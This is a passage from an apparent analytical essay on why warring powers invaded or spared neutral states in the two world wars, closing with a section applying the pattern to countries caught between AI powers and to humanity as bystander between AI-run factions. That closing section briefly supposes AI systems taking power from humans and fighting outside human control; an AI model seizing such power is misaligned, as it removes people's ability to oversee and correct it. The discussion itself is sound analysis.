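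David Lloyd George, then a British minister, denied that the Allied landing in Greece was anything like the German march through Belgium. *This Day In History* calls his denial disingenuous, but it was defensible on the day of the landing. Venizelos had protested formally, but *The Spectator* (1915) explained to British readers that he had worked out the wording with Allied diplomats. The denial became much harder to defend once the Allies stayed against the wishes of the next government.

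The two divisions that landed were too few and too late to save Serbia. The Allies kept the port, partly because they feared that Constantine would side with Germany, and by May 1916 they had more than 300,000 men there. The Germans and Bulgarians had stopped at the border so as not to push Greece into joining the Allies, but that month they crossed it in the east. The royalist government, still officially neutral, ordered its garrisons not to resist.

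The Allies responded by imposing martial law and censorship in Greek Macedonia. In December 1916 they landed 3,000 marines near Athens to make King Constantine hand over weapons, and royalist troops drove them off with considerable losses. France forced Constantine from the throne the following June. Venizelos then returned to power and declared war on Germany and its allies.

Greece fits the inequality well. Salonika had high positional value as a route to Serbia, and invasion was easy because Greece could not defend its ports against the British and French navies. The harm from other states' reactions was also small, since much of Greece wanted the Allies to win. The breach eventually brought the Allies military help, unlike Germany's breach in Belgium. A year after Greece entered the war, it had ten divisions ready, and some of its troops took part in the offensive that made Bulgaria surrender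 in September 1918.

### Iceland: no army and a good position

Germany's occupation of Norway in April 1940 broke the British blockade line between Shetland and the Norwegian coast. The next line ran through Iceland, much as Wegener had predicted in the 1920s. Iceland, a sovereign state that shared a king with Denmark, had no armed forces. Britain offered it protection and trade if it joined the Allies, but Iceland declined, according to The Spectator.

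On 6 May Churchill asked the War Cabinet to approve a landing in Iceland. He argued that the Germans had both the means and the motive to take the island, according to Kubiak (2018) in *Zajęcie i okupacja Islandii przez wojska brytyjskie 1940–1943* ("Britain's seizure and occupation of Iceland"). The navy also wanted Icelandic bases for the ships patrolling the northern blockade, a motive that *Invasion of Iceland* treats as equally important. Four warships carried about 800 men, according to Guðmundsson (2015) in *History*. The troops landed on 10 May, the day Germany invaded the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg.

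Churchill probably overrated the danger. The German navy studied a landing in Iceland that June, after the British had landed, and concluded that it could not keep the troops supplied. But Britain had almost nothing to lose by invading, so even a small p was enough, and the bases might have justified the landing even without a German threat. The Icelandic government protested and then asked people to treat the soldiers as guests.

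### The Baltic states: bases by treaty, then annexation

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania declared themselves neutral in September 1939. They lay between Germany and the Soviet Union, and their ports could shelter a Soviet fleet or serve a German attack on Leningrad. Their best protection had been each neighbour's wish to keep the other out. The German-Soviet pact of August 1939 removed that protection, because Germany secretly assigned Estonia and Latvia to the Soviet Union, then added Lithuania a month later.

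As a neutral, Estonia was obliged to intern the Polish submarine *Orzeł*, but it escaped from Tallinn in September. The Soviet government took this as proof that Estonia could not police its waters and demanded bases. That autumn all three Baltic states signed treaties admitting Soviet garrisons, which totalled tens of thousands of men, and the Soviet Union promised to respect their independence.

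In mid-June 1940, as France collapsed, Stalin accused Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania of breaking their treaties with the Soviet Union and demanded new governments and free entry for more troops. They gave in without a fight. The Soviet Union staged elections in July with one permitted list of candidates and annexed all three countries in August.

The ease of invasion fits the explanation, and so does the lack of outside reaction, since Germany consented and Britain could not help. The effect of the concessions does not fit. The Soviet Union already had its bases, so seizing the countries added little to its naval position. It may have wanted a buffer now that Germany had no enemy left on the continent, or it may have meant to annex the countries from the start.

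Finland had refused similar demands because it expected Stalin to come back for more. It lost about a tenth of its territory in the Winter War but was still an independent state in 1945. This single comparison shows that Finland's fear was reasonable, but it cannot prove that fighting was the better choice, because Finland had more room to retreat and far better terrain.

### Iran: a supply route

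Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941 made Iran much more valuable to the Allies. The Trans-Iranian Railway joined the Persian Gulf to the Caspian Sea and could carry Western arms to the Soviet army. A British company ran the oilfields in the south. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the Allies aimed to protect the oil, use the railway and stop German intelligence work.

Britain and the Soviet Union began by demanding that Iran expel its German residents. Iran refused in July, saying that it had no grounds to expel them and that doing so would breach its neutrality and bring it into conflict with Germany, according to a telegram in the Qatar Digital Library's *Persia* (1941). Like other neutrals, Iran had to satisfy belligerents on both sides, but Germany was too far away to punish it and the two powers making the demand were on its borders.

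The Soviet government also wanted to demand free transit for troops and materials. When the British War Cabinet discussed this on 28 July, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, mentioned a "Swedish precedent", presumably the German division that Sweden had let through a month earlier. He still thought it would be awkward to link transit to the expulsion of the Germans. According to the minutes in the Qatar Digital Library, the cabinet decided to leave transit out of the demand and raise it later if necessary. Iran's envoy in Washington told reporters in August that the talk of a German fifth column was only a pretext.

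He was not entirely right. A pro-German coup in neighbouring Iraq that spring had given Britain a real reason to worry about its oil. *The Pretexts and Reasons for the Allied Invasion of Iran in 1941* (2012) criticises historians for exaggerating a single cause, and the minutes support a mixture of causes. Britain wanted the Germans out, and the Soviet Union was already asking for the route.

The invasion of Iran began on 25 August. Sims-Williams (2018), a curator at the British Library, writes that within three weeks the Allies had overwhelmed the Iranian army, occupied Tehran and driven the shah into exile. Iran got no help from the United States. According to the US State Department, Secretary of State Cordell Hull had told Iran's envoy before the attack that the Germans had no respect for neutrality and that Britain was fighting desperately to stop them. Other states' reactions therefore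 did the Allies very little harm.

Trade could not protect Iran either. By 1941 it was supplying 60 per cent of Germany's imported cotton, but that mattered only to Germany, which could not help Iran. The Allied terms, which the American minister Dreyfus (1941) reported from Tehran, let the Allies move war supplies through Iran and required it to keep up "strict neutrality" while two belligerents occupied it.

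### Portuguese Timor: a preventive landing

Portugal held the eastern half of Timor, about 700 kilometres from Darwin in northern Australia. The Dutch held the western half and were at war with Japan from December 1941. In January 1942 Australia's prime minister, John Curtin, cabled London that his chiefs of staff thought a Japanese occupation of Timor would seriously endanger Darwin.

Britain, relying on its old alliance with Portugal, proposed that Dutch and Australian troops land together in Portuguese Timor. Portugal seemed to agree, but it would accept help only after a Japanese attack. The governor refused the troops on 17 December, saying in *Mr M. de A. Ferreira de Carvalho, Governor of Portuguese Timor* (1941) that nobody had attacked the colony. The troops landed the same day. The Portuguese garrison was too weak to resist, according to the Australian War Memorial's *Remembering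 1942*.

Britain then told Portugal that local commanders had acted on their own. Curtin was furious, and reminded London in *Mr John Curtin, Prime Minister, to Lord Cranborne* (1941) that the plan was "primarily yours". British officials worried that a quarrel over Timor would wreck more important talks with Portugal about using the Azores if Germany overran the mainland.

It is unclear whether Japan would have invaded Portuguese Timor without the Allied landing. After the war, a Dutch prosecutor looked for evidence that Japan had definite plans for the colony in December 1941 and found none. *Japanese Occupation of Portuguese Timor* (Laverge, 1947) could cite only some submarine sightings, a new air route and a consulate. Fernandes (2012), in *Who really invaded East Timor in World War II?*, adds that Japan left Portuguese Macau alone. Macau is a weak comparison, because it was not next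 to a Dutch territory that Japan was about to attack. But Japan's leaders did argue over whether to violate Portuguese neutrality in Timor, and the Allied landing greatly strengthened the case for doing so.

Portugal nearly restored its neutrality in Timor. It agreed with Britain that the Allies would leave once Portuguese troops arrived from Mozambique. Their ship was due around 20 February 1942, and the Allied withdrawal had begun when the Japanese landed on the night of the 19th. The ship turned back. Japan refused Portugal's repeated requests to leave, and Australian commandos fought on in the hills for about a year.

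The Allies acted as the inequality predicts, because they believed p was high and the colony was nearly undefended. They may have badly overestimated p, and their landing then made the invasion they feared more likely.

### How the occupiers treated the people

Britain went to war over Belgium in August 1914, and fourteen months later it helped land troops in neutral Greece. Democracies, a communist dictatorship and Japan's military government all entered neutral territory when they wanted it badly enough and the neutral state could not stop them. Nazi Germany behaved similarly in this respect, although its plans for the people it conquered were often unusual.

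| Territory | What happened to the government | Main harm to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | France forced out the king | Political killings and a food shortage under Allied blockade |
| Iceland | Stayed in office | Very few casualties |
| Baltic states | Soviet annexation | Deportation of about 40,000 people in June 1941 alone |
| Iran | Britain and the Soviet Union forced out the shah | Famine |
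| Portuguese Timor | Japan confined the Portuguese officials | 40,000 to 60,000 deaths |

The occupier's regime explains part of the difference. The Soviet Union abolished the Baltic states and deported people it considered hostile. The Western Allies eventually left, though Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran until May 1946, past the agreed withdrawal date.

Britain occupied both Iceland and Iran, with very different results. In Iceland it wanted harbours and airfields, paid for what it used and met no resistance. In Iran the occupiers took over the roads, the railway, labour and equipment. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Iran During World War II and the Holocaust*, this left little for farming, the harvest of 1942 failed and many people starved. Britain started a relief fund with £10,000 in August 1942, and its officials listed the fund's work under propaganda, according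 to the Qatar Digital Library's *British humanitarian efforts as propaganda in Iran during the Second World War*.

Timor suffered most in proportion to its size, losing perhaps a tenth of its people. According to figures that APSN (2026) attributes to the Timorese government, Japanese reprisals killed many of them, but so did Allied bombing and a famine that both sides helped cause by destroying farmland. Timor-Leste's president, José Ramos-Horta, agrees that staying neutral might have prevented the Japanese invasion.

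### Spain: the plan against Gibraltar

Spain's survival as a neutral is the hardest to explain. In the winter of 1940–1941, German troops stood on its northern border, Germany had no other land front, and Britain had a naval base at Gibraltar, on Spain's southern coast. Capturing Gibraltar would have closed the western Mediterranean to the British navy. On 12 November 1940, Hitler ordered preparations for Operation Felix, in which German troops would cross Spain and capture Gibraltar. The attack was planned for January.

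Hitler wanted Francisco Franco, the Spanish dictator, to join the war. When they met at Hendaye on the French border in October, Franco asked in return for French Morocco, part of Algeria and more land in West Africa, along with large deliveries of grain, fuel and weapons. Hitler could not promise the African territory without risking that the French forces there would go over to Britain. In December Franco told Hitler's envoy that Spain was not ready, and Hitler shelved the plan.

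Hitler could have invaded Spain without permission, as he had Belgium. But a German column would have had to travel about 1,000 kilometres over poor roads, and change trains at the border because Spanish track was wider. Spain was close to starvation after its civil war and relied on imports that the British navy let through, so Germany would have had to feed it. Britain would probably have seized the Canary Islands in response. By December Hitler was also preparing to attack the Soviet Union.

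The difficulty of invading Spain probably explains Germany's restraint better than trade does. Spain sold Germany wolfram, the ore of tungsten, which hardens machine tools and armour-piercing shells, but this trade became important only later. Franco's more useful concession in 1940 was the prospect of an alliance, which he never quite withdrew. Hitler had less reason to invade Spain while he thought it might soon join him. Franco's promises of help often came to little. Spain offered Germany 100,000 workers, but the number working there never reached 10,000, according to Golson's column for VoxEU.

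Britain and the United States also bought Spanish wolfram, largely to keep it from Germany, and in early 1944 they cut off Spain's oil until Franco agreed to sharply reduce sales to Germany. Worley mentions in *How coherent were the European neutrals in the context of British diplomacy* that Britain also secretly bribed Spanish generals.

### Portugal: the Azores by agreement

Portugal's most valuable territory was the Azores, islands in the middle of the Atlantic from which aircraft could hunt submarines out of reach of other Allied bases. Hitler asked his staff about the islands in the autumn of 1940, but the British navy was an obstacle to reaching them. Britain had plans to seize the Azores if Germany entered Portugal or Spain.

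By May 1943 Churchill wanted to take the Azores without asking Portugal first, but his colleagues in London persuaded him to let them ask. António Salazar, Portugal's dictator, agreed in August under the country's old alliance with Britain, and British forces arrived in October. Britain promised to respect Portuguese sovereignty over the colonies and to leave after the war. Packard's claim that Ireland was the only surviving neutral that the Allies meaningfully threatened overlooks this episode and the Allied plan for the Swedish ore fields.

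Salazar had refused to take such a risk earlier, when Germany could have answered by invading. By the autumn of 1943 the German army was retreating in Russia and fighting in Italy, and Germany only protested. Portugal also profited from waiting, because it had been selling wolfram to both sides. It let Britain buy on credit throughout the war, and by Golson's figures Britain's debt reached 28.6 per cent of Portuguese GDP by the end, a far larger share than Germany's debt to Switzerland was of Swiss GDP.

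The credit gave Britain a strong reason to keep Portugal friendly, though it is hard to believe that a debt would have stopped Churchill from attacking if Salazar had said no. An attack would also have damaged the alliance and given Franco a reason to let the Germans into Spain.

### Turkey: chromite for both sides

Turkey controlled the straits between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea, and a German army that crossed it could have threatened the Suez Canal or the oil of Iraq. Golson counts Turkey among the countries protected by large bodies of water, which is only partly true, because Germany held Bulgaria and northern Greece from the spring of 1941 and could have invaded Turkish Thrace by land. German forces would then have had to cross the straits and advance through mountains with few railways against a large but badly equipped army, and attacking the Soviet Union directly looked easier.

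Turkey made agreements with both sides. It signed an alliance with Britain and France in October 1939 and a friendship treaty with Germany in June 1941, four days before the German attack on the Soviet Union. It also sold both sides chromite, an ore that steelmakers need for hard alloys. Britain had contracted for the output until early 1943, and in October 1941 Turkey promised Germany deliveries after that in return for arms. Turkey stopped these deliveries in April 1944 under Allied pressure and declared war on Germany in February 1945, when doing so was no longer dangerous.

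Turkey's foreign minister had the invasion of Iran in mind when a British diplomat raised the question of Germans in Turkey. He assured the diplomat that they would not stay, but asked him to keep the request unofficial, saying that a formal one "smacked of our recent action in Persia", according to a telegram in the Qatar Digital Library. Britain had far less reason to invade Turkey than Iran. Turkey had a treaty with Britain and a much stronger army than Iran's, and it shielded Britain's position in the Middle East from Germany.

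### Ireland: the ports Britain did without

Until 1938 Britain had the right to use the Irish harbours of Cobh, Berehaven and Lough Swilly. Neville Chamberlain gave them up to improve relations, assuming that Ireland would lend them back in a war. In September 1939 the Irish prime minister, Éamon de Valera, refused. German submarines were soon sinking ships in the south-western approaches to Britain, and Britain needed the harbours much more from June 1940, when France fell and French ports were lost to it.

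According to Packard, de Valera did not want British or American forces to use Irish ports because Germany would then treat the whole island as an enemy, and Britain might never leave. He could not have made Britain keep a promise to withdraw.

Ireland's army was small, and the sea did not protect it from Britain, which had troops in Northern Ireland. But the British chiefs of staff estimated that holding each port against a hostile population would take a division, and after Dunkirk Britain had very few properly equipped ones. An attack would also have angered Irish Americans while Britain was trying to get American help.

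Britain could also use its bases in Northern Ireland instead of ports in the Irish state. These bases could protect convoys on the northern route, so Britain sent shipping that way. Packard thinks that without them Britain might well have occupied Irish territory. De Valera regarded the partition of Ireland as an injustice, and that was probably why he stayed out of the war. He still helped Britain quietly by providing weather reports and letting its flying boats cross a strip of Irish territory to reach the Atlantic.

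### What the misfits reveal

The inequality covers only two choices for a belligerent, invading the country or leaving it alone. Britain had a third choice in Portugal, which was to ask for the part of the country it needed. In the earlier numerical example, a positional value of 95 justified an invasion even if the enemy was certain to stay away, because the costs on the other side of the inequality came to 90. Suppose the neutral instead leases the belligerent an airfield that provides 60 of those 95 and goes on trading as before. Conquest would then add only 35 while the costs remained 90, so it would no longer be worthwhile.

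Such a deal is possible only if the other side cannot punish the neutral for it. Portugal could make one in 1943, as Sweden could over its railways in 1940, but Belgium in 1914 would have had to fear France. The stronger power must also settle for what it is given, which the Soviet Union did not do with the Baltic states. Iran might have offered transit if the Allies had asked only for that, but the War Cabinet chose to demand something else first.

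Greece shows another weakness of the inequality, which treats a neutral as a single decision-maker. Venizelos invited one side in, and seven months later the royalists let in the other. When a country's leaders disagree about who will win, they can give both belligerents a local partner and a legal excuse.

Once one belligerent has entered a neutral state, its enemy also has less to gain by staying out. Both Salonika and Timor became part of the front soon after the Allies arrived. But the second invasion was not automatic. Germany and Bulgaria waited at the Greek border for months because they still hoped to keep Constantine from joining the Allies. Salazar could offer Japan nothing comparable, and Japanese troops arrived in Timor nine weeks after the Allies.

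## Which factors separate the invaded from the spared

Germany invaded in four of the ten cases and held back in six. The table scores each case as German leaders could have seen it at the time. It scores the invasions at the moment of decision, and the other cases as of August 1914 (the Netherlands and Switzerland), 1917 (Norway and Sweden) and the summer of 1940 (Sweden and Switzerland). The denial column already allows for the chance that the enemy would come, so it corresponds to pD in the inequality.

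| Case | Positional value | Denial value (pD) | Cost of invasion | Usefulness as a neutral | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 1914 | High: best way round the French forts | Medium: a French advance was possible | Low: weak army, good roads and railways | Low: little that Germany would miss in a short war | Invaded |
| Belgium, 1940 | High: route to France, lure for the Allied armies | Medium: Allied troops could threaten the Ruhr | Low: easy ground, next to Germany | Low: shielded the Ruhr, but Hitler expected this to end | Invaded |
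| Netherlands, 1914 | Low: Germany could do without Limburg | Low: no British landing in prospect | Medium: would delay the march and expose its flank | High: imports through Rotterdam | Spared |
| Netherlands, 1940 | High: airfields for attacking Britain | Medium: Allied bombers could use the same airfields | Low: airborne troops could fly over the floods | Low: Britain could choke off the trade | Invaded |
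| Norway, 1917 | Low: no plan to fight in the Atlantic | Medium: Britain might take a base | High: British fleet nearby, no troops to spare | Low: mostly served the Allies | Spared |
| Norway, 1940 | Medium: bases, which the naval staff doubted it could use | High: the Allies wanted to cut off the ore | Medium: few troops, but nearly the whole fleet at risk | High: Narvik ore and sheltered shipping | Invaded |
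| Sweden, 1917 | Low: no route or base that Germany needed | Low: British surface ships could hardly enter the Baltic | Medium: a sea crossing while the army was busy elsewhere | High: iron ore | Spared |
| Sweden, 1940 | Low: Germany could already use the railways | Low: German troops in Norway blocked the way | Medium: 400,000 men and a threat to wreck the mines | High: iron ore and transit | Spared |
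| Switzerland, 1914 | Medium: a harder way round the French forts | Low: a French advance was unlikely | High: army ready for war, fortified passes | Medium: guarded Germany's southern flank | Spared |
| Switzerland, 1940 | Low: Germany had already beaten France | Low: no Allied army within reach | Low: weak army, idle German divisions | Medium: coal route to Italy | Spared |

These are judgements, and another reader could reasonably move several of them one step up or down. The table leaves out other states' reactions (R), which mattered most in 1914, when the invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the war.

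### One factor at a time

Resources alone cannot explain the outcomes. Sweden had the most valuable mines of the five countries, and Germany invaded it in neither war.

Army size does not separate the invaded from the spared any better. In the figures for 1937–1940, Belgium had the largest of the five armies and Norway the smallest, and Germany invaded both.

The number of modern aircraft seems to fit the outcomes much better, but this is probably a coincidence. In Golson's comparison of the European forces, the two countries spared in the second war, Sweden and Switzerland, had 257 and 200, while the three that fell, Belgium, Norway and the Netherlands, had 50, 24 and none. There are ten ways to pick two countries out of five, so an irrelevant quantity would put Sweden and Switzerland on top one time in ten, and anyone who tries ten such quantities should expect to find about one that fits.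 Another reason for doubt is that Swiss pilots had orders not to fight in the summer of 1940.

Norway is the exception to the pattern that belligerents spared states whose neutrality was useful to them. Its neutrality was far more useful to Germany in 1940 than in 1917, yet Germany invaded in 1940.

Ease of invasion fits eight of the ten cases. The exceptions are Norway in 1940, which Germany invaded at the risk of its fleet, and Switzerland in the same year, which Germany had the troops to invade but did not. High positional value fits better than any other single factor, and its only exception is Norway in 1940.

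### Combining the factors

All ten cases fit the rule that Germany invaded a neutral state when its positional or denial value was high. Positional value explains the invasions of Belgium in both wars and the Netherlands in 1940, and denial value explains the invasion of Norway.

The rule leaves out the difficulty of invasion only because none of the ten cases combined high value with high difficulty. Spain and Ireland, which are not among the ten, combined both, and they escaped invasion largely because an attack would have taken too many troops. If the rule also requires that invasion not be very difficult, it also fits Luxembourg, Denmark, Greece, Iceland, Iran and Portuguese Timor. It fits the Baltic states poorly because the Soviet Union already had bases there when it annexed them.

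The value of a neutral's position also depends on how difficult the alternatives are for an invader. The Swiss route round the French forts was worth less in 1914 because Belgium offered an easier one. The fall of Norway likewise made Sweden safer in 1940, and the fall of Belgium did the same for Switzerland. In each case, the invasion of one neutral helped protect another, so the ten outcomes are not independent tests.

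A rival rule that leaves out location does almost as well. Under this rule, Germany invaded only where invasion would be easy and the country was of little use to it. Nine of the ten cases fit, again with Norway in 1940 as the exception. The main reason to prefer the rule based on location is that Schlieffen, Moltke and Hitler all wrote about location in their plans before the invasions.

A rule like this could fit by luck. Each of the four factors can be split in two ways (high against the rest, or low against the rest), which gives eight yes-or-no tests. Joining two tests on different factors with "and" or "or" gives another 48, for 56 rules in all. Four invasions can fall among ten cases in 210 ways. If they had fallen at random, the chance that at least one rule would fit perfectly would be at most 56/210, or about 27 per cent, which is too high to treat the fit as proof.

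Hindsight is a more serious problem. Norway gets a high score for denial value partly because historians now know what the Allies were planning. In January 1940, the German naval staff did not think a British occupation was imminent. If the score were based on their view alone, it would be medium, and the rule would not predict the invasion. Ideally, people who had read the documents but did not know the outcomes would assign the scores, but such people would be hard to find.

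### What two centuries of state deaths add

Germany also made all ten decisions, and it was unusual in its ambitions and in having strong enemies on both sides. Fazal's research on state death is a useful check because it covers many aggressors since 1816.

In this research, a state dies when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) reports that a state died about once every three years between 1816 and 1945, and that about a quarter of all states died violently in that period. An anonymous study guide to Fazal's 2004 article gives a count of 50 deaths among 202 states, 35 of them violent.

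According to the guide, the article identifies buffer states from a list of enduring rivals, which are pairs of states with a long record of military disputes. It draws lines between the outer borders of each pair and counts any state inside the lines as a buffer, unless an ocean separates the rivals. The resulting list of buffers includes Belgium.

The method is event-history analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. It estimates the hazard, meaning the chance that a state that has survived to a given year will die in that year, and how much each characteristic multiplies that chance. By the guide's figures, being a buffer state multiplied the hazard of violent death by about 2.4 and of any kind of death by about 3.1. After 1945, the hazard of violent death was about 6 per cent of its earlier level.

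Buffer states were 2.4 times as likely to die violently as ordinary states, which is a large difference, but a buffer still had a good chance of surviving. If, hypothetically, an ordinary state had a 0.5 per cent chance of dying violently each year, a buffer would have a 1.2 per cent chance. Over thirty years, about 14 per cent of ordinary states and about 30 per cent of buffers would die.

Belgium and Switzerland both lie between France and Germany, so being a buffer cannot by itself explain why they fared differently. According to the publisher's summary of Fazal's *State Death* (2007), buffer states are likely to die except in rare cases where something limits their neighbours' resources or incentives. Both the difficulty of invading a state and its usefulness as a neutral could be such limits.

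The definition also misses places like Norway, which lay beside a contested sea instead of between two land powers. Fazal's own case studies include a similar example, the Dominican Republic, which the United States occupied in 1916 partly because it feared that Germany would gain a foothold in the Caribbean. It did not count as a buffer in the data, but the fear that a rival would get there first was much the same as in Norway or Iceland.

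Neither power nor alliances had much measurable effect on whether states avoided violent death. Army size doesn't explain the ten outcomes either. The difficulty of invasion may still matter, because the index of power measures only a country's overall military, industrial and demographic strength. It leaves out mountains, a distant capital and an invader's shortage of troops that year, any of which can make a weak country hard to attack.

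State death also differs from wartime occupation. German troops held nearly all of Belgium from 1914 to 1918, but the Belgian government kept an army in the field and ran its own foreign policy from France. The Dutch and Norwegian governments did much the same from London in the Second World War. Fazal counts prolonged occupation as state death, but leaving out the state deaths of the Second World War did not change the main results. About half the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back. The data also omit invasions of very small countries such as Iceland, which fall below the population threshold.

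### Buffers or border disputes?

A state between two rivals often has territorial disputes, so its position may not cause its death. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, add these disputes to the analysis and find that involvement in one reliably predicts state death. They argue that territorial disputes raise the stakes of a conflict.

Territorial disputes do not explain much about the ten German decisions. In 1940 Germany had a claim to Eupen and Malmedy, two districts it had lost to Belgium after the First World War, but it invaded Belgium for other reasons. It had no old border quarrel with the Netherlands or Norway. Territorial disputes do more to explain the Soviet demands on Finland.

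In *How States Die*, the political scientist Douglas Lemke tested both explanations on a much wider set of cases, including both recognised states and bodies that govern territory without foreign recognition, such as Somaliland. The chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) considers whether territorial disagreements cause both buffer status and state death. It finds strong evidence that being a buffer is dangerous, but none that territorial disagreements have an effect. Buffers also lose more wars, which explains part of their higher death rate. Lemke finds no relation between a state's strength and its death, much as Fazal did.

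This is a broader test, not a strict replication. Gleditsch notes in a review that Lemke's definition of state death is unconventional because it includes cases where a group holding territory takes over from the government. The finding on buffers is more convincing because it held under such a different definition. The result on territorial disputes is harder to interpret, because Valeriano and Van Benthuysen may be right about recognised states even if the effect disappears in the wider group.

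### Did concessions buy survival?

Golson gives usefulness a much larger role. The thesis compares Spain, Sweden and Switzerland using the economist Paul Samuelson's idea that people's choices show what they want more reliably than their words do. Golson therefore measures the neutrals' trade, loans and labour and gives less weight to what their diplomats said.

The three countries had very different governments, but their concessions followed a similar course. Germany got its best terms after it defeated France in 1940, and from 1943 the neutrals increasingly gave way to the Allies. Swiss credit to Germany under the clearing system reached 990 million francs, or 12 per cent of Switzerland's 1938 national income. Golson concludes that economic concessions were the only way these countries could keep their independence.

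The figures are convincing evidence that neutral governments adapted to whichever side was stronger. They are weaker evidence that the concessions prevented an invasion, because Germany decided whether to invade and Golson mostly measures the neutrals' choices. Golson acknowledges that the figures do not capture non-economic pressure, and that explaining the policies would require more research into how governments reached them.

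Another difficulty is that all three countries survived. Golson argues that Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway had offered Germany only limited concessions before it invaded them. But these countries had traded with Germany too, and in the winter of 1939–1940 Norway and Sweden had accepted much the same limits on their exports to Germany. Sweden made its big concessions only after Germany had invaded Norway, so they cannot explain why Germany invaded Norway and not Sweden.

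The timing is also a problem in the Swiss case, since most of Switzerland's credit and gold purchases came after the dangerous summer of 1940. Golson could reply that Germany was thinking about future benefits, so a promise of trade might have protected a neutral before the goods arrived. This is plausible for Swedish ore and the coal trains through Switzerland, which Germany already relied on in 1940, but less so for services that became important only in 1941 or 1942.

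Survival may also have caused some of the concessions. Sweden and Switzerland had few other places to buy coal or sell goods, so they would have traded heavily with Germany even without fear of an attack. Sweden did well out of this trade, so it does not look much like a payment for protection. Sweden's surplus of imports from Germany came to 1.8 billion kronor, or 14.9 per cent of its 1938 national income.

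Golson also cites work by the economist Bruno Frey and colleagues on wartime bond prices, which found that after June 1940 investors saw little risk that Germany would invade Switzerland, especially compared with other neutrals. Golson takes this as a sign that the Swiss concessions were working. But investors may simply have noticed that Germany no longer had much reason to attack, and bond prices can't show why they thought the risk was low.

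Trade did not reliably protect states in earlier periods. Fazal finds that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, African and Asian states with commercial treaties with Britain or France were more likely to lose their independence than Latin American and Middle Eastern states that hosted British or French embassies and consulates. This is a reason to doubt that trade protects states in general, but it doesn't show whether trade protected Sweden, because a German attack there would have been very different from colonial conquest.

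Moltke's decision to spare the Netherlands, partly for the sake of its ports, is the best evidence for Golson's view, though the thesis does not cover it. Moltke gave this reason before the war, so it is not a later explanation by historians. Trade could protect the Dutch because Moltke had another route, but it could not protect Norway once Hitler thought the Allies would keep trying to cut off the ore.

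In a later VoxEU column, Golson writes that neutrals had to combine economic usefulness with military defence. This is more plausible than the claim that concessions alone were decisive. If Germany could get most of what it wanted through trade, even a defence certain to fail could make an invasion more trouble than it was worth.

### Spared or only postponed?

Sweden and Switzerland were still independent when Germany lost the war in May 1945. If Germany had won, it might have attacked both. The table can therefore explain only why Germany did not attack them while it was fighting other enemies.

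A German victory would have removed much of what protected Sweden and Switzerland. Germany would have needed less Swedish ore for weapons and fewer Swiss francs to buy tungsten abroad. It would have had plenty of troops and no strong enemy left to react. But it would also have had less military reason to invade, since it would no longer have needed to keep an enemy out of the Swedish mines or the Alpine passes. The remaining motive would have been the wish to dominate Europe, which the inequality does not include.

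Germany would then probably have tried threats before using troops. If the Swiss had submitted, as many leading Nazis expected, and given Berlin control of their foreign policy, this would be a state death under Fazal's definition, but the table would still list Switzerland as spared.

The Netherlands might have faced something similar after a German victory in the First World War. The war aims that Bethmann Hollweg's office drafted in September 1914 would have left the country outwardly independent but closely tied to Germany.

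Trade and deterrence might not have kept Sweden and Switzerland safe indefinitely, since Germany could have attacked later. But delay helped them greatly because it lasted until Germany began to lose. They only had to remain less urgent than Germany's other targets for about three years, from the summer of 1940 until 1943. After that, the Allied armies did more to protect them than anything they could offer Germany. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also gained time by letting Soviet garrisons in during the autumn of 1939, but only about eight months.

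## How far the pattern applies to bystanders between AI-run factions

Some researchers expect AI systems to direct much of the strategy and armed force of powerful states before long, or to take power from humans altogether. Either could produce AI-run factions, whose strategy and forces AI systems largely direct, with or without humans in charge. People who live within reach of two warring factions but fight for neither would be bystanders, as the Dutch and Norwegians were in 1939.

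The comparison covers two different situations. In one, a country without leading AI lies between powers that have it, such as the United States and China. Its position resembles that of the wartime neutrals, because humans still govern on all sides. In the other, AI systems that no human controls fight each other. Humanity as a whole is then the bystander, and it may lack much of what protected neutral states.

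### Countries between the United States and China

Most advanced economies do not build leading AI systems and must get them from abroad. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, thinks their freedom to deal with both the United States and China depends on what those two powers want from AI. If the two treat it mainly as a weapon and share their best systems only with trusted partners, other countries will have to pick a patron. If they treat it more like oil, a country with something useful to sell can trade with both. Leicht considers a mixture the most difficult case. The United States might restrict its systems while China sells cheaper ones freely, and a country that chose the Chinese systems could later find that it needed the American ones.

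Depending on a foreign supplier for AI is risky in itself. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* warns that the supplier could steal data, withhold its best systems or impose bad terms. But a country that avoids foreign systems for this reason may fall behind economically and militarily. Sweden's dependence on German coal created the same dilemma.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* lists four responses: specialising in one part of the AI supply chain, aligning with the United States or China, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or using systems from several suppliers. It gives the United Arab Emirates, which used its money and energy to obtain American data centres and access to advanced models, as an example of alignment on good terms.

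The American data centres also gave Iran something to attack. On 1 March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute. But *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an Iranian news agency said the Bahrain strike was also deliberate. The attacks interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region, and were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any war.

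The US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, but RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these data centres held any of it. The Gulf states are American allies and so were not strictly neutral, but a neutral host would face much the same problem, because cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers or say where they keep each one's data. Norway had a similar problem with the *Altmark*, when it could not convince Britain that it was policing its own waters.

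Data centres are less tied to a place than the airfields that Hitler wanted in the Netherlands. After the strikes, Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. An enemy may therefore gain little by capturing a data centre, but it can gain by destroying one. That takes a few drones instead of several divisions, so a neutral country might suffer repeated attacks without an invasion. Undersea cables are harder to replace. Kahn counts 17 that pass through the Red Sea, carrying most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa.

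### Chips as leverage

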